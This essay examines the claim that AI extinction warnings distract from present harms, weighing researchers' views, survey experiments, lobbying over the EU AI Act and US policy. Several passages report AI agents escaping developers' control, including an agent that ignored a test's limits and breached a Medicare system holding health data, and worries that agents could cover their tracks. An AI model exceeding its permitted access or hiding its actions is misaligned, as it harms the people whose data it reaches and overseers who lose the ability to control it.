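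Some of the people who know these systems best are still very worried. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the Hugging Face report, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. These informed judgements deserve some weight, but they aren't measurements. Cotra's percentage describes how closely the attack resembled a takeover, not the probability of one. Her more practical worry was that future agents might cover their tracks better, which would make the absence of a worse incident less reassuring.

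Gebru held to her position in an interview on 1 October, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that company leaders were marketing their products as "superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She thought the real story was regulatory capture, meaning that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. She had a recent example of companies agreeing to rules that no one could enforce. Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026) reported that President Trump and technology executives had signed voluntary safety standards two days before the interview.

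An AI agent can be both faulty and dangerous, however. An agent that ignores the limits of a test is faulty, and the fault matters more if the agent is also good at hacking. The Medicare breach fits both sides' concerns because an AI acted outside its developer's control in a system that handles people's health data, and the government didn't know for months. Noble's demand that companies answer for the harm their products cause applies to this breach as much as to a biased search result.

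### Noble and her colleagues

Noble and Gebru have been friends since Gebru lost her job at Google. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which does AI research outside the large companies and hires labour organisers and refugee advocates as well as academics. Noble advises DAIR but is not an author of everything it or Gebru publishes.

The best-known reply to the pause letter is an example. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* dates it to 31 March 2023 and attributes it to Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. The four had written "Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper on large language models that the pause letter cited, and they replied in that capacity. Noble wrote neither the paper nor the reply.

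The four agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic media. But they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They argued that the harms come from people and corporations that deploy automated systems, so regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices (DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*). Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

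This states the distraction claim much more clearly than anything Noble said about the pause letter, which she criticised as a way for companies to catch up. Gebru has also gone further in explaining why people give these warnings. She told Duran that their coded message is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought the companies had been talking more about danger ahead of their stock market listings, and were now using it as an excuse not to list. Because her explanation fits both listing and not listing, it does little to predict which a company will choose.

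Buolamwini's objection starts from systems that misjudge people. She and Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender and found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, against 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Matching a suspect's face to a photograph is a different task, so the study doesn't by itself explain the wrongful arrests that Buolamwini campaigns against. In one such arrest, in 2023, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours after a false match.

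In her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), Buolamwini says she doesn't believe AI systems pose an existential risk by themselves as superintelligent agents. The term "x-risk", short for existential risk, makes her think of the people AI is harming now, whom she calls the "excoded". She also argues that companies afraid of ending humanity could prove it by not releasing the tools they say might do so. She redefines "x-risk" much as the May letter redefines "existential", though she didn't sign that letter. Unlike its signers, she also says that she rejects the superintelligence scenario, which makes it clear that she disagrees about the facts as well as the word.

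Chowdhury worries about who gets to respond. She told Rolling Stone India that the warnings amount to companies saying they will build something horrible enough to kill us and that only they have the skills to deal with it. "That is insane," she said. Her criticism applies fairly to Hinton's faith in technology companies but poorly to the pause letter, which called for outside auditors and new regulators. Chowdhury's own work also shows that outsiders can contribute. In August 2023, her nonprofit helped run an event where thousands of members of the public looked for flaws in chatbots from eight companies. Outsiders also did the detailed investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI chose to let them in.

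Noble, Gebru, Buolamwini and Chowdhury all want outside scrutiny of AI companies and rules that protect the people AI systems already affect. Gebru and Buolamwini reject the superintelligence scenario outright, and Chowdhury mocks language models as "spicy autocorrect". Noble has called belief in superintelligence dangerous, but she has said less than the other three about whether AI could ever cause extinction.

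In June 2023, the leaders of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), an academic meeting, published a statement on AI harms. They wrote that researchers already had tools to make AI safer and called on policymakers to use them. VentureBeat contrasted the statement's focus on current harms with the pause letter and the extinction statement. Neither Noble nor Chowdhury is on FAccT's published list of more than 250 signers.

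| | Letter of 8 May 2023 | Reply to the pause letter | FAccT statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noble | Signed | Not an author | Not listed |
| Gebru | Signed | Co-author | Signed |
| Buolamwini | Not a signer | Not an author | Signed |
| Chowdhury | Not a signer | Not an author | Not listed |

The statement was for members of the conference's own community, and Noble works mainly in other fields, so her absence doesn't mean that she disagreed. That October, her Center on Race and Digital Justice joined more than 80 other groups in asking Congress to put the rights and wellbeing of Americans at the centre of its work on AI, according to TechEquity's *To Congress* (2023).

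The FAccT signers weren't all sceptics about extinction. They included Kasirzadeh, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and David Krueger, who had signed the extinction statement a few weeks earlier. Another signer, the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, cited a working group that wanted urgent attention to both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon".

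## Whether extinction warnings displace attention and regulation

In October 2023, Buolamwini wrote that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In causal terms, the distraction claim is that extinction warnings lead the public, editors and funders to give present harms less thought, space or money, and lead governments to pass fewer or weaker rules against those harms. Noble has measured neither effect, so the evidence mostly tests a claim that her colleagues and allies make.

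If extinction warnings displace attention, people who read them should worry less about present harms such as biased software, and those harms should get less coverage and funding than they otherwise would. If the warnings displace regulation, rules against discrimination should stall while rules on extreme risks advance. But rules against discrimination can also fail because companies and politicians dislike regulation in general. In that case, both kinds of rule should get weaker, and the people weakening them should be citing cost and competition.

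### How extinction headlines affect readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the prediction about readers directly. Between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments. All were in the United States except 1,500 British people in the second experiment. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

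Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed their ratings of immediate harms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people, US) | Study 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | Study 3 (4,800 people, US) |
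|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The only clear effect goes against the distraction claim. In Study 1, people who read headlines about existential risks thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms. They also rated AI's capability to cause existential harm about a quarter of a point higher on the five-point scale, so they did take in the headlines. In Study 3, participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

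Only the drop of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the claim, and it narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The drop didn't reappear in the larger Study 3, but that study had no British participants, so we can't use it to check whether the drop came from them.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

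Her caution makes sense because a survey participant can worry about two things at once, while an editor has one front page and a Senate committee has limited time for hearings. The control group also does not reflect the choice that editors face. If a newspaper runs a story about extinction in place of one about a wrongful arrest, we would want to compare people who read the first story with people who read the second, not with people who read nothing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

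Extinction warnings may not hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in communications and policy, argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation. They found that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings are unlikely to displace many other issues from public attention, though they could still appeal to a minister or a wealthy donor.

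### Editors, funders and summit organisers

The evidence on news coverage is thin. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines by Roe and Perkins (2023) as showing that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. This supports the complaint that extinction gets a lot of space, but we can't learn from headline counts what the papers would have printed instead. Newspapers gave far more space to AI stories of every kind after ChatGPT came out, so an extinction story could have replaced one about property prices rather than one about AI's present harms.

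Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew after the warnings, and that funders kept supporting organisations in the field. For example, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, when it also renewed its support for Gebru's institute. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest.

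These grants make it unlikely that the warnings caused an immediate collapse in funding, though the organisations might have received more without the warnings. Noble complained in May 2026 that philanthropists were withdrawing from feminist work, which suggests that funding has since become harder to get, but neither account of her remarks connects the withdrawal with extinction warnings.

The British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 is better evidence for displacement. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one covered AI's effects on society, including discrimination. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, much as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but the summit still gave discrimination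 less room, and few people who work on it attended.

US Vice President Kamala Harris responded to the talk of extinction by talking more about present harms. In a speech at the American embassy while she was in London for the summit, she described an older man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Noble and her co-signers had used "existential" in this wider sense in May. After the speech, the Tech Oversight Project (2023) and its allies thanked Harris for "shifting public attention to these immediate harms".

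### Lobbying over Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts strict duties, such as human oversight, on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include hiring, education and policing. Perrigo (2023) revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had tried to narrow this category while its chief executive toured the world calling for regulation. The company told officials that GPT-3, the model before ChatGPT, was not itself a high-risk system. It also wanted exemptions for software that drafts job descriptions or exam questions. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 included much of what OpenAI had asked for.

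These are the kinds of protection Noble cares about, so the lobbying supports her distrust of the companies, but it doesn't support her claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. OpenAI sent its paper in September 2022, six months before the pause letter. It won by playing down danger, arguing that its own safety measures were good enough.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that 84 of the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 were with companies and trade associations, and 12 were with civil society groups. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says the focus on existential risk helped firms get this access and distracted from harms. But the company papers it quotes are not about existential risk. Microsoft called copyright disclosure "disproportionate and burdensome", and 150 European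 companies warned about costs and lost productivity.

One Microsoft paper fits the distraction claim more closely. In October 2023, the company asked negotiators to regulate only the most capable foundation models, the large models on which other products run. That would have exempted many weaker foundation models. But within days, Google asked the negotiators to reject special rules for the most advanced models. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 covers both high-risk uses and the most powerful models, so concern about one did not keep the other out of the law.

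Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the best recent case for displacement in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, observes that official papers on AI from before 2023 discussed documented risks and never listed societal collapse. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

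The speech shows that the warnings changed how a powerful politician described the problem. The last step of the argument is less convincing, because the Commission first proposed delaying the high-risk duties in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. Kayser-Bril also doubts that the company heads planned this together and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

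### What Washington did in 2023

The American voluntary rules are weak evidence either way. Seven companies agreed to them in July 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced eight more in September. According to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, the first seven promised to do security testing for biological and cyber risks and to report flaws publicly, including effects on fairness and bias. Nobody could enforce either promise. If the commitments took the place of a law, they did so for extreme risks as much as for discrimination.

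Meanwhile, officials and campaigners kept working on present harms. On 25 April 2023, a month after the pause letter, four federal agencies announced that they would use existing law against discrimination by automated systems. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Two weeks after the extinction statement, Givens (2023), who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology, told a Senate hearing that Congress could act at once on "concrete issues" such as the unfair use of AI in public benefits.

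Noble's centre, which Safiya U. Noble's website now calls the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, joined this effort in October. It was one of 87 organisations that signed the letter to Congress, by Human Rights Watch's count (2023). TechEquity's summary of the letter lists only present harms, including false facial-recognition matches and hiring software that screens out disabled and older applicants. The signers also asked Congress to consult the communities that AI affects. Six days earlier, 16 members of Congress had pressed President Biden on similar harms, according to Senator Markey's office (2023). But letters are only demands, and people may write more of them when they feel ignored, so what the government did next is a better test.

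On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order that addressed both concerns, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. It also told agencies to issue guidance against discrimination by AI in housing and federal benefits, and asked for a report on AI in criminal justice, including the kind of risk score that Noble criticises. A defender of the distraction claim could fairly point out that the firmest duty on companies concerned extreme risks, while much of the civil rights part was guidance. Still, the order did cover discrimination, even though it came five months after the extinction statement.

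Congress was slower. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised a Politico investigation into Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on extreme AI risks. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators leading on AI under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had one of these fellows. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress away from more immediate rules.

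The Horizon Institute, which placed fellows, answered that its programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" (Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). The plan Schumer and the three senators published in May 2024 called for at least 32 billion dollars a year in AI research spending, but no comprehensive law on extinction risk or present harms followed. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of someone without consent. Such deepfakes are a present harm, though not the institutional discrimination that Noble studies.

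By 2024, much of the industry was openly arguing against the extinction warnings. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign, led by IBM and Meta, to persuade lawmakers that AI was "less an existential danger than a crucial business opportunity" and that strict rules would help China. Companies would have had little reason to pay for such a campaign if fear of extinction reliably protected them from regulation.

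### The setbacks since 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised to do so because the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The revocation removed the backing for the civil rights guidance and ended the duty to report safety tests on powerful models. Both sides of the 2023 argument lost, as would be expected if the cause was general opposition to regulation.

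The "Preventing Woke AI" order of July 2025 is a harder case. Trump told federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, and treated diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to that neutrality. His AI plan, published the same day, recommended removing references to the same ideas from federal guidance on AI risk, but kept tests of advanced models for national security dangers. Work on bias suffered while some work on extreme risks survived, which fits the distraction claim. But the administration objected to anti-bias work on political grounds, and would have done so even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

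Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite worries about its effect on technology companies. Legislators postponed it in 2025. Trump attacked it by name that December, saying it might force AI models to give false results, and legislators weakened it in 2026. Opponents complained about business costs and the idea of algorithmic discrimination, and extinction played no obvious part.

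California has regulated both catastrophic risks and present harms from AI. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks, partly because of similar complaints about the burden on the state's AI companies, as Swoboda and colleagues note. He also signed several bills on deepfakes that year. A year later, he signed a milder law on catastrophic risks in the same three days that state rules against discrimination by hiring software took effect.

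An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU's duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models, which include rules about extreme risks, had already begun to apply in 2025. This sequence could suggest displacement, but the Commission said it delayed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and companies needed simpler rules. The same amendment also addressed a present harm by banning apps that make fake nude images of people.

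Companies also fought the rules on general-purpose models. In early 2025, Meta called a draft of the EU's code for these models "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

The warnings could also have done damage more indirectly. As Swoboda and colleagues report, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday makes AI seem so powerful that countries race to build it, and a government that thinks it is in a race will resist regulation of every kind. That would explain why both sorts of rules have weakened, so the setbacks don't rule out this effect. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment, including an almost eightfold rise in generative AI investment during 2023. They're probably right about the investment, but ChatGPT's success and the warnings could both have encouraged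 governments to race.

### Is it fair to single out extinction?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks people apply the distraction claim selectively. In his example, nobody says we should stop discussing police incompetence because it distracts from police corruption. Interest in one problem tends to help people who are worried about the other, and Byrnes expects the same of AI. He suspects that the real competition is over status, because if the people who warn about extinction turn out to be right, their opponents lose standing on everything else.

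One reader answered him with a different comparison. Suppose newspapers were full of stories about demons possessing police officers. A police reformer who didn't believe in demons would reasonably call the stories a distraction. Gebru sees superintelligence in roughly the same way. The answer works, but it makes the claim that the warnings distract depend on whether they are baseless, and evidence about headlines and lobbying can't settle that.

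Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction claim into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, dominance by technology executives, corporate talk about the future, and legislation aimed at future AI. For each, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction warnings cause it, and whether it would distract from present harms. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported, but accept that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can judge the argument on its merits. Its main weakness is that they often treat a lack of evidence for an effect as a reason to doubt that it exists, when hardly anyone has tried to measure it.

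Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) make an argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that doesn't depend on the warnings having displaced anything. On the day the extinction statement came out, they wrote that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that most signatories seemed to think runaway AI was some way off. They said people who misuse AI to gain wealth and power would do serious damage much sooner. They also asked why anyone should trust us to handle future risks if we won't deal with the ones we already have.

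The escapes by AI agents in 2026 weaken the part of the argument about timing, since they make loss of control look much more urgent than it did in 2023. The part about power holds up better, because a company that can't contain its agents also decides what to disclose about them. Lazar and colleagues had already warned against trusting the people who create a danger to control it.

### Rules that would serve both concerns

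Lazar and colleagues recommend institutions that reduce existing risks and prepare for new ones. A legal right for independent researchers to examine AI systems is an obvious place to start. Northpointe could decide how much outsiders saw of COMPAS, as OpenAI could with the Hugging Face attack.

Deadlines for reporting incidents would also help. After something like the Medicare breach, a duty to notify people quickly would matter both to anyone worried about agents escaping and to the patients whose data was in the system. The same duty could apply when a company discovers that its software has been wrongly rejecting job applicants.

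Employees are often the first to know about problems. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's contracts restricted them from warning regulators. California's 2025 law protects staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, and legislators could extend that protection to staff who report discrimination. People who care mainly about extinction also have reason to support this extension if *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) is right that the harms of existing systems can make other existential risks worse.

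Some regulatory choices can't address both extreme risks and present harms. Many laws on extreme risks apply only to models that took a huge amount of computing power to train, so they wouldn't cover a simple scoring tool like COMPAS. A discrimination audit wouldn't detect an agent breaking out of a test. Regulators would need different tests and specialists for each kind of problem, and with a fixed budget they would have to decide how many of each kind of specialist to hire.
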